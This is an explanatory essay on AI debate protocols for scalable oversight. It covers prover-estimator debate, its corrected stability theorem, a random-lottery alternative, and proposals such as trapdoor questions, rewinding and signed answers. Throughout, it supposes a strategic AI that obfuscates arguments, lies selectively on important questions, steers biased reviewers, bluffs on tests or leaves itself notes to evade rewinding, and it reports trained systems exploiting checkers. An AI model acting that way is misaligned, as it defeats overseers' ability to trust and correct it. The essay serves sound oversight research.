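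These are upper limits from a proof, and a trained checker might need far less. With 64 customers, the reviewer would just look at every account. The theorem is interesting because the checker's effort doesn't grow with the difficulty of finding the flaw. For the claims about RSA-2048, a checker that only states its doubts wouldn't need to factor the number, as it would if it had to name the false claim.

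However, the proof does not give a practical way to find this checker. It starts with a checker that considers every combination equally likely, and looks for a test, made of a few runs of the author, that tells the checker's probabilities from the truth. Whenever it finds one, it shifts the probabilities to defeat that test, a standard method called online gradient descent. The number of shifts has a fixed limit, and the finished checker only has to repeat them, which keeps it fairly small. But choosing the right shift each time requires the true answers, which take exponential computing power to obtain, so Brown-Cohen and colleagues write that the procedure "cannot be run".

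So they have proved that a good checker exists. In the discussion under Brown-Cohen and Irving's post, Pfau asked Barnes whether her concern was that the mere existence of a small checker was too weak to matter in practice. Her objection was about completeness, and nobody in that exchange said whether existence alone is too weak.

The hope is that ordinary training will find a good enough checker. Someone could measure a language model's doubts from the probabilities it assigns to words such as "true" and "false", or by asking it the same question many times and counting the answers. Lechner and colleagues criticise debate theory in general because a winning strategy can exist that nobody can learn. In their model, the debaters must learn from the verdicts what the reviewer will accept. They construct a case in which two opposing debaters never learn the right answers, although two cooperating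 debaters would learn them after a fixed number of mistakes. Their model is simpler than prover-estimator debate, with yes-or-no verdicts and no probabilities, so the result doesn't show that training must fail here. But *When Debate Fails* (Guan and Hou, 2026) reports that AI systems trained on prover-estimator games settled into strategies that exploited the checker's weaknesses or conveyed no information.

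### Who has to move first?

Brown-Cohen and colleagues state their result about training as a Stackelberg equilibrium, in which one player, the leader, commits to a strategy, the other player makes the best reply to it, and the leader could not do noticeably better by committing to something else. The author has to be the leader. An honest author can safely commit to its strategy because that strategy works against any checker, but the checker in the proof is built by playing one particular author against itself, so it works only against that author.

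Together, the two guarantees imply that the author answers few questions wrongly at equilibrium. Suppose the author could answer all but 2% of questions honestly, with a sturdy argument. By doing so, it would receive almost the full 1/ρ^(d+1) on average. If it answers a share γ of the questions wrongly, the soundness theorem limits that average to about (1 − γ)/ρ^(d+1). At an equilibrium, switching to honesty can't bring a noticeable gain, so γ must be small. With the margins that Brown-Cohen and colleagues choose, γ is below 5%.

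This means that the checker has to keep up with the author during training. They recommend updating the checker several times for each update to the author, so that the author always faces something close to the best reply. Li and colleagues, all of whom also worked on the corrected paper, describe the equilibrium as technically much weaker than the field's usual goal, a game where honesty is each side's best strategy whatever the other does. They expect training to be much more stable and tractable when the game has that property.

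### What was wrong with the first version?

Brown-Cohen, Irving and Georgios Piliouras published the first version of the protocol in June 2025. Brown-Cohen and colleagues report in a footnote to the July 2026 version that the original main theorem contained an error. The definition of stability measured errors in conditional probabilities when it should have measured errors in marginal ones. Lijie Chen, Jiawei Li and Zhiyang Xun, who co-wrote the new version, found and fixed the mistake.

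A claim's marginal probability is how likely it is to be true. Its conditional probability is how likely it is to be true given that certain other claims are true or false. In the payment example, each of the four claims that a customer group is in order has a marginal probability of 75%. But if the first three claims are true, the fourth group must contain the double payment, so the fourth claim has a conditional probability of 0%.

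The difference matters because a dishonest checker can claim that several things might go wrong together. Suppose a conclusion holds if at least two of three tests pass, and all three do pass. If the checker may understate each conditional probability by at most one percentage point, it can make the conclusion look only about 0.03 points less likely, because two tests would have to fail independently. By that measure the argument is very robust. But the checker could instead claim that each pair of tests has a 0.5% chance of failing while the third passes. Each test belongs to two pairs, so this understates its probability of passing by only one point, but it understates the conclusion's probability by 1.5 points.

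The author can pursue only one test, so it can expose only the one-point error. Under the old definition, as Barnes described it, a claim's error had to be smaller than the largest error among its subclaims. When the checker is allowed to link its doubts, a claim's error can always be at least as large as the errors in its subclaims. In the two-out-of-three example it is 1.5 times as large, so ρ is 1.5. The corrected rewards account for this growth by multiplying the weight by ρ in each round.

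The conditional figures also caused problems when the author took one into the next round. In the payment example, if the random source had drawn the first three groups as in order, the checker's figure for the fourth would have been 0%. An author who took that group into the next round and called 0% too low would have been right three times in four.

Brown-Cohen and Irving's forum post is easier to read than the paper, but it describes the 2025 rules, with conditional estimates and a reward ratio above 2 that counts rounds upwards. Barnes's comments also date from that version. Her point that the protocol doesn't recognise long, fragile arguments still applies to the new version, which also needs sturdy arguments.

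### Could the author steer the reviewer into a mistake?

Letting the author choose the path assumes that the reviewer judges the last claim correctly, or at least makes no systematic mistakes. In a comment under Brown-Cohen and Irving's post, Charlie Steiner asked what would happen if people always rated gloomy claims as improbable and cheerful ones as probable. The author writes the subclaims and picks which one to pursue, so it could lead every debate to a cheerfully worded falsehood. The checker would then lose, because its figures would contradict what it had said earlier if it predicted the reviewer's mistake, and the reviewer would disagree with it if it kept to the truth.

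Irving agreed that this bias is a big problem. It isn't specific to this protocol, since it could spoil even a procedure that asked a person about every leaf, though some protocols might resist certain biases better than others. He was particularly concerned about organisations that plan to use these methods to supervise safety research done by AI, since "people love to be optimistic that new safety schemes might work."

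### Why is a good training signal not a verdict on one plan?

Suppose the reviewer isn't training anything and just has to decide whether to accept the agent's payment program after one debate. The author picks a path, the reviewer checks one customer's account and finds it in order, and the author receives 1/64. This happens in 63 out of 64 debates about the faulty program and in every debate about a sound program when the checker is lying. The record is the same in both cases, so the reviewer can't use it to tell whether the program is sound. Someone who approved every program whose author came out ahead would approve the faulty one 63 times out of 64.

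In training, the rare debate that exposes the fault affects the author's average reward. The author averages zero for the false answer and 1/256 for the honest one, and over enough debates it will learn from the difference. But the rewards are noisy. If the author keeps insisting that the checker is too pessimistic, it takes roughly 4,000 debates to separate its average of zero from 1/256 by two standard errors. A developer can run that many debates. Brown-Cohen and colleagues suggest that the developer can then tell from the author's average reward whether training has succeeded, because an author who can't give honest, sturdy arguments will fall below a known threshold.

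They also acknowledge that they don't prove the judge can tell which side is right on every question, and they describe the reward as correlated with correctness, "but imperfectly so". They believed such a guarantee could hold only on average, but Li and colleagues have since proved one that holds for each question, provided the arguments are sturdy.

The reviewer might do better to ignore the rewards and ask for the checker's opening probability. In the payment example this was 0%, which was what the reviewer needed to know, but the checker could give that figure only because the shop's totals didn't match. Suppose that half of all such programs are sound, half contain one double payment, and neither side can tell which kind a program is. A checker that answered 50% for every program would then satisfy the theorem, because the author couldn't distinguish its figures from the truth. Its answers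 would be correct on average but wouldn't help the reviewer decide whether a particular program is sound.

Because the guarantee is only an average, a strategic author could also lie selectively. An equilibrium in which fewer than 5% of answers are wrong can still include nearly 50 wrong answers in a thousand, and the theorem doesn't limit which ones. An author who lied about one question in a thousand would give up, on average, only a thousandth of the honest reward, and that question could be the most important one. The average is also taken over the training questions, so it may not hold for a kind of plan that never came up in training.

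Zhang and colleagues make the same distinction across the wider field. Most work on verifying AI output either uses verification to train a model or assumes that whoever checks the output does so correctly, while they study a person reviewing an answer from a finished model. They ask whether a guarantee limits that person's chance of accepting a false answer whatever strategy the author uses, or only limits an average error over many tasks. The soundness theorem for prover-estimator debate holds against any strategy the author might choose, provided the checker can adapt to it, but the quantity it limits is an average over many questions.

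## Which sound arguments does this remedy turn away?

Prover-estimator debate turns away sound arguments that are fragile, meaning that small doubts about the parts can add up to a large doubt about the whole. A dishonest checker can deny the conclusion of a fragile argument while being only slightly wrong about each subclaim, so the author has no large error to expose. Brown-Cohen and colleagues accept this loss. Under their rules, an honest author with a fragile argument looks the same as an obfuscating one, so neither can get a high reward.

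### How far can small doubts move a conclusion?

Suppose an author has split a claim into subclaims, and everyone agrees on a rule for combining them, such as "the claim is true if most of the subclaims are". A checker may assign any joint probabilities it likes to the subclaims, as long as its probability for each one, taken singly, is within ε of the truth. The argument is ρ-stable if, whatever the checker does within that limit,

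P(the rule gives the wrong answer) ≤ ρ × ε.

If ρ = 4 and a checker is off by at most one percentage point on every subclaim, it is off by at most four points on the claim itself.

Suppose a claim holds if more than half of 60 published studies are correct and support it, and 40 do. To overturn the claim, the checker has to say that at least ten of those 40 are wrong, which would leave at most 30. If it gives each of the 40 a probability of at most ε of being wrong, the average number of wrong studies is at most 40ε. Every scenario that overturns the claim includes at least ten wrong studies, so those scenarios have a total probability of at most 40ε/10, or 4ε. The checker can reach this limit by saying that there is a 4ε probability that a random group of ten studies is wrong, so ρ is exactly 4.

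Suppose a true plan has q steps that must all hold, and the checker says that exactly one is wrong, with each equally likely. Its error is only 1/q on each step but 1 on the whole plan, so ρ = q. In the shop example, where each claim split into four that all had to be true, this gave ρ = 4.

For such a plan, the new rules are no better than plain recursive debate, where a checker that picks subclaims at random reaches the one false leaf in a tree with d levels once in q^d debates. In prover-estimator debate, the advantage of honesty shrinks in proportion to 1/ρ^d. This is a large improvement when ρ is far below q, but no improvement when the two are equal.

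The table shows how much an honest author's reward depends on the margin. Each row has 60 subclaims at every split, and the last column gives the smallest average reward after three rounds, when the largest amount at stake is 1.

| Rule | True subclaims | Failures needed to overturn the claim | ρ | Honest reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| More than half must hold | 60 | 30 | 2 | 1/16 |
| More than half must hold | 50 | 20 | 2.5 | 1/39 |
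| More than half must hold | 40 | 10 | 4 | 1/256 |
| More than half must hold | 35 | 5 | 7 | 1/2,401 |
| More than half must hold | 31 | 1 | 31 | 1/923,521 |
| All must hold | 60 | 1 | 60 | 1/12,960,000 |

A bare majority is therefore nearly as bad as a chain of necessary steps. With 31 studies in favour and 29 against, one bad study changes the answer, so the checker can doubt the conclusion while assigning only a small chance of error to each of the 31.

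The number ρ equals fractional block sensitivity, a quantity already known in complexity theory. A set of subclaims is a sensitive block if reversing all of them would reverse the conclusion. Fractional block sensitivity is the largest total weight that can be given to the sensitive blocks when the blocks containing any one subclaim weigh at most 1 in total. In a plan with q necessary steps, each step is a block by itself and can have weight 1, so the total is q. Among the 40 favourable studies, every group of ten is a block, and the total is 4. The two quantities are equal because a dishonest checker's story is a weighting of this kind, in which a block's weight times ε is the probability the checker assigns to exactly those subclaims being wrong.

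### What can an honest author count on?

The completeness theorem has two conditions, that the author's argument is ρ-stable at every split and that the author can correctly answer every subclaim it raises. If each condition holds on all but a share γ of the questions, then on at least 1 − 2γ of them the author can expect an average reward of at least

1/ρ^(d+1)

against any checker, however much computing power it has. Here d is the number of times the author splits a claim.

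The floor comes from making each round's weight larger than the last by ρ, the same factor by which the checker's error can shrink. Suppose the checker's opening probability for a true conclusion is too low by e, which lowers the author's opening reward by e/ρ^(d+1). To stay consistent, the checker must be wrong by at least e/ρ about some subclaim. The author expands that subclaim, and the checker must then be wrong by at least e/ρ² about something below it. By the last claim the error may have shrunk to e/ρ^d, but the reviewer's verdict has a weight of 1, so the checker loses e/ρ^d, which is ρ times what it gained. Giving up consistency earlier doesn't help the checker, because the weight is smaller but the error has had fewer rounds to shrink.

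This works only if the developer set the weights for an argument as fragile as the one the author gives. If the weights assume ρ = 4 but every split has 60 necessary parts, the checker's error after three rounds is 1/216,000, while its gain from denying the true conclusion is 1/256. The honest author then gets about one 800th of the intended reward. Setting the weights for ρ = 60 would protect the author but cut the guaranteed reward to about one 13-millionth, which would take an enormous number of debates to detect.

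The author must be able to answer its own subclaims, a requirement that is easy to overlook. In the discussion under Brown-Cohen and Irving's post, Irving explained that without it "you can do silly things". For example, an algebraic technique can rewrite a problem as a polynomial defined at many more points than the original, so that every fact about the problem is reflected at many of them. Any argument then has plenty of independent evidence and can be made stable, but the author may have no feasible way to work out what that evidence is.

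### Which real plans are sturdy?

An honest author needs only one sturdy argument for a conclusion, even if there are many fragile ones. To show that a 617-digit number is prime, the author could split the range of possible factors in two about 2,048 times and claim that no part contains a factor. All the claims are true, but the honest reward is 1/2^2049. The Miller–Rabin test gives a much better argument. Each run uses a number chosen from a large set. A prime passes for every choice, while a composite passes for at most a quarter of them. To deny that the number is prime, a checker would have to claim that three quarters of the possible runs fail, so ρ is 4/3.

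Brown-Cohen and colleagues expect good test coverage to play this role for code. The checker may doubt whether any single test proves much, but if the tests support each other, the code probably still works. How well this works depends on what the author claims. The claim "The new search page is faster for most users" can hold despite a few bad measurements, but "No customer is ever charged twice" is harder to support, because finding no double charges in 63 accounts doesn't rule one out in the 64th.

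Sometimes the author can weaken the claim so that it holds despite some errors. *How to Avoid Debate*, by Chen, Kalai and Xi (2026), deals with computations whose result survives wrong answers to a small share of the questions put to people. Li and colleagues point out that this is a special case of a bounded ρ. If the conclusion survives errors in any share s of the answers, ρ is at most about 1/s. A plan to move ten million customer records without losing any has ten million necessary parts. The claim "We will lose no more than 1% of the records" has a ρ of about 100, however many records there are. The company would have to decide whether that weaker promise is acceptable.

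Proofs and long chains of necessary steps have no such margin. Regrouping a thousand steps into tens or hundreds doesn't help, because the argument still has a thousand leaves. A formal proof that a computer can check line by line doesn't need a debate, but most long chains of reasoning about physics, software or policy are informal. Such chains are also common in plans. For example, a contract must be signed before the equipment arrives, and the equipment must arrive before anyone can test it.

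### Can independent evidence make a fragile argument sturdy?

The 2025 version of the paper contained a theorem that seemed to show that an argument could be made stable if each human judgment in it had enough independent pieces of evidence behind it. The method was to replace every judgment with a majority vote over its evidence, as John von Neumann did in the 1950s to build reliable machines from unreliable parts. Brown-Cohen and Irving's post still reports this result, but the corrected paper of July 2026 no longer contains it and leaves open when stable arguments exist.

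The corrected definition of stability shows why the result was in trouble, because it lets a checker claim that all the evidence for one judgment fails together. Suppose a plan has 100 necessary steps, each confirmed by nine tests that all pass, and would fail if five tests failed on any one step. A checker can claim that the tests for one step have failed as a group, and that the step could be any of the 100. The value of ρ over the 900 tests is 100 × 9/5, or 180, which is worse than the 100 for the steps without tests.

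Chen and colleagues also suggest redundancy, by rephrasing a question or asking several people and taking the majority answer. This works well against random errors. If each of a hundred steps is tested nine times, random failures will rarely include the five on a single step needed to change the majority. Redundancy is less reliable when failures share a cause, or when a checker claims that they do.

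Even the 2025 theorem left the reviewer with a hard job, because Brown-Cohen and Irving's team had no general way to check that pieces of evidence were independent. *Correlated evidence can quietly break debate’s stability construction*, a short forum note that its author presents as unchecked, works out how much damage hidden correlation could do. If every study of a drug relies on the same faulty database, and there is a 5% chance that the fault matters, the majority is wrong 5% of the time whether there are nine studies or nine thousand, even though each study looks fine on its own. If the correlation between errors is only 0.01, any number of studies provides at most about as much evidence as 100 independent ones.

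### Barnes, Irving and the 2020 examples

Barnes objects that the protocol does not solve the examples Barnes and Christiano gave in 2020. Those examples included honest arguments that were long and conjunctive. For such arguments, ρ is as large as it can be, so an honest author earns almost nothing.

Irving doesn't seem to have answered that remark, which Barnes addressed to Pfau. He had replied "I agree with this!" to her opening comment, which played down how much the paper should change people's views. She also wrote there that the paper's title, *Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate*, was a bit misleading and that she expected the team to change it. The July 2026 version has the same title, though its abstract claims only to "mitigate" the problem.

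Another reader asked for a claim that might have no stable argument. Barnes replied that stability and compactness trade off. She wrote that what matters is how fast the reviewer gets evidence about who is lying while exploring the tree. She understood the definition of stability to exclude any argument in which errors accumulate, including a proof that needs all its steps. Irving replied by listing three requirements: stability, compactness and the author's ability to answer its own claims.

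Barnes was describing the 2025 definition. The corrected one no longer excludes conjunctive arguments outright, but checking one takes about as much work as reading the whole tree. A proof with sixteen steps, in two levels of four, gives its honest author at least 1/64, which is quite workable, but a reviewer could simply read all sixteen steps. Barnes's objection still holds for long conjunctive arguments, and Brown-Cohen and Irving say in their post that they have not settled whether most questions have stable arguments in practice.

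### Letting chance choose

In 2026, Li and colleagues published a different protocol for the same sturdy arguments. The checker again chooses what to expand, but at random, whereas prover-estimator debate leaves that choice to the argument's author. Before the debate, everyone agrees on a rule for combining subclaims and on a limit for ρ.

1. The author splits the current claim and says of each subclaim whether it is true or false. If these answers don't add up to what the author said about the current claim, the author loses.
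2. The checker calculates ρ for the split. If it is over the limit, the author loses at once for relying on too sensitive an argument.
3. Otherwise the checker draws one subclaim at random, with probabilities that follow from the same calculation, and the author has to defend its answer to that one.

At the bottom the reviewer judges a single leaf, and the author wins if its answer was right.

Suppose the author says that 40 of the 60 studies support its claim, but in fact no majority does. Then at least ten of the 40 answers are false. The checker ignores the 20 studies the author has conceded and picks one of the 40 uniformly at random, so it has at least a 1/4 chance of picking a false answer. In general, the chance is at least 1/ρ per round and at least 1/ρ^d for a debate of d rounds. Three levels of such splits have 216,000 leaves, but each debate has at least a 1/64 chance of exposing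 a false conclusion. After 191 debates, the chance that none has exposed it is below 5%.

The checker needs to understand the argument's structure well enough to see which subclaims the conclusion depends on, but it doesn't need to know which answers are false. If every part of a plan must hold, the lottery gives each part the same chance of being picked, so the checker again has to guess where a flaw might be.

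The guarantee holds for every kind of author. The author has to commit to its answers before the random draw, and the chance of exposing a false conclusion is at least 1/ρ^d, however much computing power the author has and even if it knows where the flaw is. An author who plans around the draw therefore faces the same minimum risk as one who has made a mistake. In prover-estimator debate, by contrast, the checker had to know what the author knew, and the proof built a separate checker for each author.

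The combining rule is probably the best opening left to a strategic author. Li and colleagues assume that people can easily verify a split is valid, and they let the rule refuse any split that is hard to verify. Suppose the author lists 60 studies and leaves out 30 that found the opposite. Every answer about the 60 may be correct, in which case the lottery will find no errors and somebody has to notice that the list is incomplete.

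### What does the lottery add, and can anything beat it?

The lottery's guarantee holds for each question separately, not just on average, so a reviewer who has run 191 debates about one research project has evidence about that project. The lottery also makes honesty each side's best strategy whatever the other does, which is the field's usual goal and one that prover-estimator debate did not achieve.

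An honest author with a sturdy argument wins every debate as long as the reviewer never misjudges a leaf. But one loss can be enough to reject a conclusion, and a reviewer who wrongly faults 1% of true leaves has about an 85% chance of faulting at least one over 191 debates. The reviewer could instead compare rates of loss, which are about 1% for a sound argument and 2.5% or more for a false one, but telling them apart reliably would take roughly 700 debates.

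Both protocols cover the same problems because both depend on the same ρ. In prover-estimator debate, ρ limits how large a lie the checker can hide in small errors, and in the lottery it limits how well the author can hide a false answer among true ones. These limits are two forms of one optimisation problem, since the largest total weight that fits on the sensitive blocks equals the smallest total weight on the subclaims that gives every sensitive block at least 1. The checker uses the subclaim weights to run its lottery. The author must still be able to answer every subclaim it raises.

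Li and colleagues call the lottery instance-optimal, which means that no other method can do much better on any particular argument tree, not just on the worst tree in a large class. Their proof covers any checker that learns about the leaves only by asking the reviewer. However the checker spreads its m questions, there is some group of leaves that would overturn the conclusion if they were false, and the checker has at most an m/ρ^d chance of asking about any of them. If only those leaves are false, the checker will usually get the same verdicts as it would for a sound argument. In the three-level tree of studies, a checker needs at least 58 verdicts to be right 95% of the time, so the lottery's 191 is about three times the minimum. In the conjunctive tree with more than a million leaves, the same theorem gives the minimum of 944,000 verdicts mentioned earlier.

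The theorem does not rule out a method that uses something besides the reviewer's verdicts. Li and colleagues suggest that a checker might use its own ability to solve the problems the author can solve, or the limits on the author's computing power. Older results on interactive proofs get past such barriers by using the inner structure of the computation that produces the verdicts. Li and colleagues think this is implausible for human judgment, because someone would need to "read the code" behind it.

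## What other ways out have been proposed?

Prover-estimator debate and the lottery both reject long arguments in which every step is necessary. Several other proposals would accept some of those arguments, but each requires something that the two debates don't, such as the full text of the argument or a signature on every answer.

### Write out every step

*Scalable AI Safety via Doubly-Efficient Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and Piliouras, 2024) proposes a protocol that removes the guessing by making the argument's author write it out in full.

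1. The author writes out every step of the work, including a prediction of what a person would say wherever a step calls for human judgment.
2. The checker names one step that it considers wrong, along with the earlier steps that this one relies on.
3. The reviewer reads only those steps and judges the disputed one. The author wins if it is right, and the checker wins if it is wrong.

The theorem about an equally informed checker uses this protocol, in which a single human judgment can settle an argument of any length. The checker can find one false leaf among a thousand because it can go through all of them. Arguments with long chains of necessary steps also pass, as long as both sides can predict exactly what the reviewer would say about each step.

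Brown-Cohen and colleagues also give a version with drill-down, for tasks that need little memory. The author states how things stood halfway through the work, the checker disputes the first half or the second, and they repeat this until one step is left. Here too, the checker doesn't have to guess, because it has done the whole task itself and knows how things should have stood at the halfway point. Drill-down is therefore safe from obfuscation when the checker can redo all the work.

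The 2024 paper also has a version for judgments on which people disagree. For each step, the author states the probability that a person would say yes. The two sides then draw an answer at random with that probability and go on to the next step. Each side supplies part of the randomness so that neither can rig the draw. If the checker thinks a probability is wrong, it stops the debate, and the reviewer polls people about that step alone. For example, in a review of studies on caffeine and learning, the author might say that 75% of people would find a clear flaw in a certain study. The author wins if the poll result is close enough to 75%.

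This version also needs a sturdy argument. The amount of work it takes depends on a number K, which limits how much errors in the steps can grow. If every probability is off by at most one percentage point, the conclusion is off by less than K points. K is about 1 for an average of many people's answers, but it is enormous for the question of whether an odd number of people said yes, because changing one answer reverses the result.

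The poll doesn't grow with the length of the argument, but it is large. With K = 1, the published protocol calls for about 20 million answers to the disputed question, and with K = 10, about 2 billion. Even then, the proof guarantees the honest side a win in only 60% of debates, so a developer would have to repeat them. These numbers come from a proof, and a practical version might need far fewer answers.

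In this proposal, people judge steps only during training. Afterwards the two AIs still debate, but the user trusts the author's answer unless the checker points out a flaw, so the decision about each plan depends on how well the checker learned to point out flaws.

The protocol fails when the version of the argument that a person could judge is too long to write. An AI may have learned a quick way to answer some question from its entire training data, while a person might be able to follow the reasoning only by going through a vast amount of that data. *Debate, Oracles, and Obfuscated Arguments* notes that the gap between the two can't be exponential if the extended Church–Turing thesis holds, because human judgment is itself a computation, but a much smaller gap is enough to cause trouble.

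Suppose an AI needs 10,000 steps to solve a problem, and each step takes another 10,000 to explain to a person, so the full argument has 100 million steps. The AI could write only its own 10,000 steps and expand the one that the checker disputes, for a total of 20,000. But this is ordinary drill-down, and if the argument is obfuscated, the checker has to expand all 10,000 steps, which removes the saving. Brown-Cohen and colleagues left open whether some protocol could handle arguments too long to write out while keeping the honest side's work manageable.

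### Test the author with planted questions

When an author claims to know the answers to thousands of questions, the checker could test whether the author can answer questions of that kind at all. In the version the 2024 post explores, the checker makes up a similar question whose answer it already knows (the post calls this a trapdoor) and asks a fresh copy of the author that hasn't seen the debate.

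The idea works for factoring. Suppose the author again claims that none of a million intervals contains a factor of RSA-2048. The checker picks two large primes, multiplies them and shows the copy only the product. It then chooses an interval that contains one of the primes and asks the copy whether that interval contains a factor. To the copy, this looks like any other question about a large number. If the copy answers "no", as the author did for every interval of RSA-2048, the checker produces the prime and wins.

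The checker must be able to make questions with known answers with little effort, and the author must be unable to tell them from the questions in a real argument. If the checker chose its primes carelessly, the author might recognise the test and admit that it didn't know the answer, but keep bluffing about RSA-2048.

The post gives an example in which the checker can't meet the first condition. A cryptographic hash function turns any text into a scrambled string of fixed length. Computing the string is easy, but nobody knows a practical way to find a text that produces a particular string. Suppose the author's argument depends on questions of the form "Is there an addition to this text that makes its hash all zeros?" To plant such a question, the checker needs a text and an addition whose joint hash is all zeros. For a 256-bit hash, finding such a pair would take about 2²⁵⁶ attempts, far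 more than either the checker or the author could make.

Planting becomes easy again if the question is changed slightly, to "Is there an addition to this text that gives this particular hash?" The checker can pick the text and the addition first, compute their hash and then ask about it. Someone who sees only the text and the hash can't tell that the checker already knew the answer. The same method works for several well-known hard puzzles, because the person setting the puzzle can start from a solution and build the puzzle around it. It fails when the question fixes the result in advance.

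The post also considers a more general recipe. The checker picks a problem and a candidate solution at random. If the candidate works, the checker asks the original question. Otherwise it asks the opposite question, which the candidate does solve. But opposite questions can be far harder. For example, a computer can easily find a route of at most 50 kilometres between two towns, but no fast general method is known for finding one longer than 50 kilometres that never passes the same place twice. Even an honest author would fail such a test.

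If a program has an unknown bug, the checker could plant a double charge in a copy of the code and ask whether a particular group of customers is charged correctly. But the planted bug would have to resemble the real one, and nobody knows what the real one looks like.

A reader of the post raised a more basic objection, that the copy could just answer "I don't know". The copy would notice that it lacked the factors of the planted number, so it could behave differently from the author in the main debate, who might know the factors of the original. Someone replied that the protocol would need a guarantee that the planted and original questions are about equally hard. Repeated answers of "I don't know" to the planted questions would then be evidence that the author couldn't answer the original ones either. They admitted that they didn't know how to state such a guarantee in a useful form, and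 said a different protocol with better properties was on its way, presumably prover-estimator debate.

### Spread every flaw over the whole argument

Planted questions are meant to expose the author's ignorance. Complexity theorists have an older method that needs no checker and makes the flaw itself easy to find, by rewriting the argument so that a single mistake shows up almost everywhere.

Suppose an argument rests on 1,000 answers, each recorded as 1 for yes or 0 for no. The author draws a curve through all of them, using a polynomial of degree at most 999. The arithmetic wraps around at a large prime, say 1,000,003, as hours do on a clock, so the curve has 1,000,003 points. Two different such curves can meet in at most 999 places, so changing even one answer changes the curve at more than 99.9% of its points. The reviewer can therefore catch the change by looking at one point chosen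 at random.

The reviewer still needs to know the right value at that point. For a mathematical argument they can work it out, because logic translates into arithmetic. For example, "A and B" becomes A × B, which can be calculated for any numbers, including ones that stand for neither true nor false. The most famous result of this kind is the PCP (probabilistically checkable proof) theorem. It shows that any solution that is quick to check can be encoded so that reading three randomly chosen bits gives the reviewer a real chance of noticing an error. Repeating the test raises that chance.

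Now suppose each of the 1,000 answers is a judgment about whether a particular study has a clear methodological flaw. The random point might be number 731,204, but there is no study with that number, and people can judge only studies that exist. They could compute the value at that point by judging all 1,000 studies and drawing the curve themselves, but the method was supposed to save them that work.

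A result in complexity theory relativises if it still holds when everyone can put questions to a black box, a source of answers whose workings nobody can see. In debate research, the black box stands for human judgment and can also stand for a laboratory or a database. The 2024 paper on doubly-efficient debate points out that the PCP theorem does not relativise, and neither does the related theorem that one author can convince a quick reviewer of any true claim in PSPACE.

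A cleverer encoding of the argument does not solve the general case either. *Relativized Succinct Arguments in the ROM Do Not Exist* (Barbara, Chiesa and Guan, 2024) proves that no method lets one author give a quickly checkable argument for every computation that consults a random black box. This holds even if the reviewer may ask questions back and the author has limited computing power. The obstacle is arguments in which every answer matters. If a drug candidate has to pass 1,000 laboratory tests and fails one of them, a reviewer who repeats a few of the tests will probably miss the failure.

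Chen and colleagues prove that if the black box that supplies the answers is a polynomial of low degree, and the reviewer can question it at any point, then one question is enough to check an argument, however fragile. They hope to extend this to other sources that a simple machine learning model could imitate. It is unknown whether human judgment is regular enough for that.

### Fix the answers first, then draw at random

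Debate avoids the negative results because a second AI points to the bad step, but this helps little for someone who trusts neither AI. Chen and colleagues therefore restrict the kind of argument. Their approach needs no checker, but it requires a procedure whose result stays the same when any small share ε of the answers is wrong.

In one of their protocols, the author completes the whole procedure and records every question and answer. It sends the reviewer a short cryptographic fingerprint of the record so that it can't change an entry later. It also proves, using the kind of method that works for ordinary mathematics, that the recorded answers lead to the stated conclusion. The author must then reveal entries that the reviewer picks at random. A false conclusion requires more than a share ε of the answers to be wrong, so with ε = 5% the reviewer needs 59 random checks for a 95% chance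 of catching a wrong answer.

These are the ordinary random checks that a reviewer could make of any long argument. The fingerprint stops the author from tailoring answers to the entries the reviewer opens, and robustness ensures there are enough wrong answers to find. A strategic author therefore gains nothing by knowing where the errors are. The fingerprint protocol assumes that the author can't break the cryptography. Chen and colleagues also have a protocol that is safe against authors with unlimited computing power, but it needs more messages and more work from the reviewer.

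The robustness requirement rules out any argument that a single hidden flaw could overturn. That includes honest arguments with many necessary steps, which prover-estimator debate also excludes. Length becomes a problem again, because the author has to carry out the whole procedure and can't unpack only the disputed parts. The author's predictions also have to be very accurate. If an honest author mispredicts 2% of the reviewer's answers, 59 checks will find at least one mismatch 70% of the time, so the reviewer would have to allow a few mismatches.

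The reviewer also has to know the procedure beforehand. Chen and colleagues list as an open problem the tasks that people don't know how to do, yet those are the tasks people most want an AI's help with. If the author also wrote the procedure, somebody would have to judge whether it was good, and a strategic author could write a dishonest one.

Guan, Kalai and colleagues (2026), in *Efficient Scalable Oversight via Rewinding*, replace the fingerprint with a saved copy of the author, which is possible only when the author is an AI running on the reviewer's machine. The reviewer saves the AI's state when it finishes its record and restores that state before every question, so the AI can't remember earlier questions or adapt its answers to them. Cross-examination in debate similarly relies on saved copies, but there the opponent asks the questions.

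Rewinding makes the protocol more efficient and removes the need for cryptographic assumptions. Guan and colleagues question whether it is prudent to rely on these assumptions now that AI is being used to scrutinize them more. They point to recent AI-discovered results against the exponential time hypothesis, a standard assumption about how hard certain problems are. If those results hold, they also give a faster attack on widely used elliptic-curve cryptography. On an ordinary computation with no outside answers, the author in the rewinding protocol finished about twice as fast as in a leading cryptographic system.

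Guan and colleagues also tried the protocol on the handwritten digits from the 2018 debate experiment. The author claimed that a weak classifier would recognise a certain digit in most of a set of random six-pixel views of an image. The number of views ranged from 256 to about 67 million, but the reviewer always had to consult the classifier only about 76 times to bring the chance of accepting a false claim below one in a trillion. With the largest number of views, the reviewer's computing took about an eighth as long as checking every view directly, while the author's took about sixty times as long.

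The researchers acknowledge that this test was easy. They selected images for which reversing the result would have required changing more than an eighth of the answers, and about 30% for the typical image. Because the result was a simple majority, the reviewer could have learned it without an author by sampling about 76 views. The protocol becomes useful when later questions depend on earlier answers or when a long calculation follows the answers, and the experiment included neither.

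The guarantee fails if the AI can store anything outside the state that the reviewer restores. A coding agent that keeps notes in a file could leave itself a message about earlier questions, unless the reviewer restores the file too. Guan and colleagues also assume that saving and restoring a large model takes no resources, although every question requires it.

### Have every answer signed

Chiesa, Guan and Yıldız (2026), in *Can AI Oversight Be Zero Knowledge?*, offer a way to handle fragile arguments without a checker, though they mainly want to verify claims about confidential data, such as medical records. In their construction, whoever answers a question digitally signs the question and answer together, and the argument's author can't forge that signature. The author then gives a short proof that the conclusion follows from properly signed answers. If a drug candidate failed one test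 out of 1,000, a claim that it passed them all would be caught, because the author would have no signed pass for that test.

Signatures move the trust to the signer, who has to sign only genuine answers and keep the signing key secret. They suit a laboratory that runs tests anyway, or a database on secure hardware. They are much less useful for human judgment, because the author can't use predictions of what a person would say. A person has to answer and sign each question, so an argument with a million judgments needs a million signed answers. A company could have an AI model sign in place of people, but then it would have to trust the model's judgment.

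### Leave the mathematics to a proof checker

Reliance on human judgment limits the older methods, so it makes sense to keep it out of the parts of an argument that don't need it. Proof assistants such as Lean are programs that check every step of a proof written in a formal language, so an author can't obfuscate a formal proof. An author who had to formally prove that each range contains no factor of RSA-2048 would fail at the first range that did contain one, and nobody would need to know in advance which range that was.

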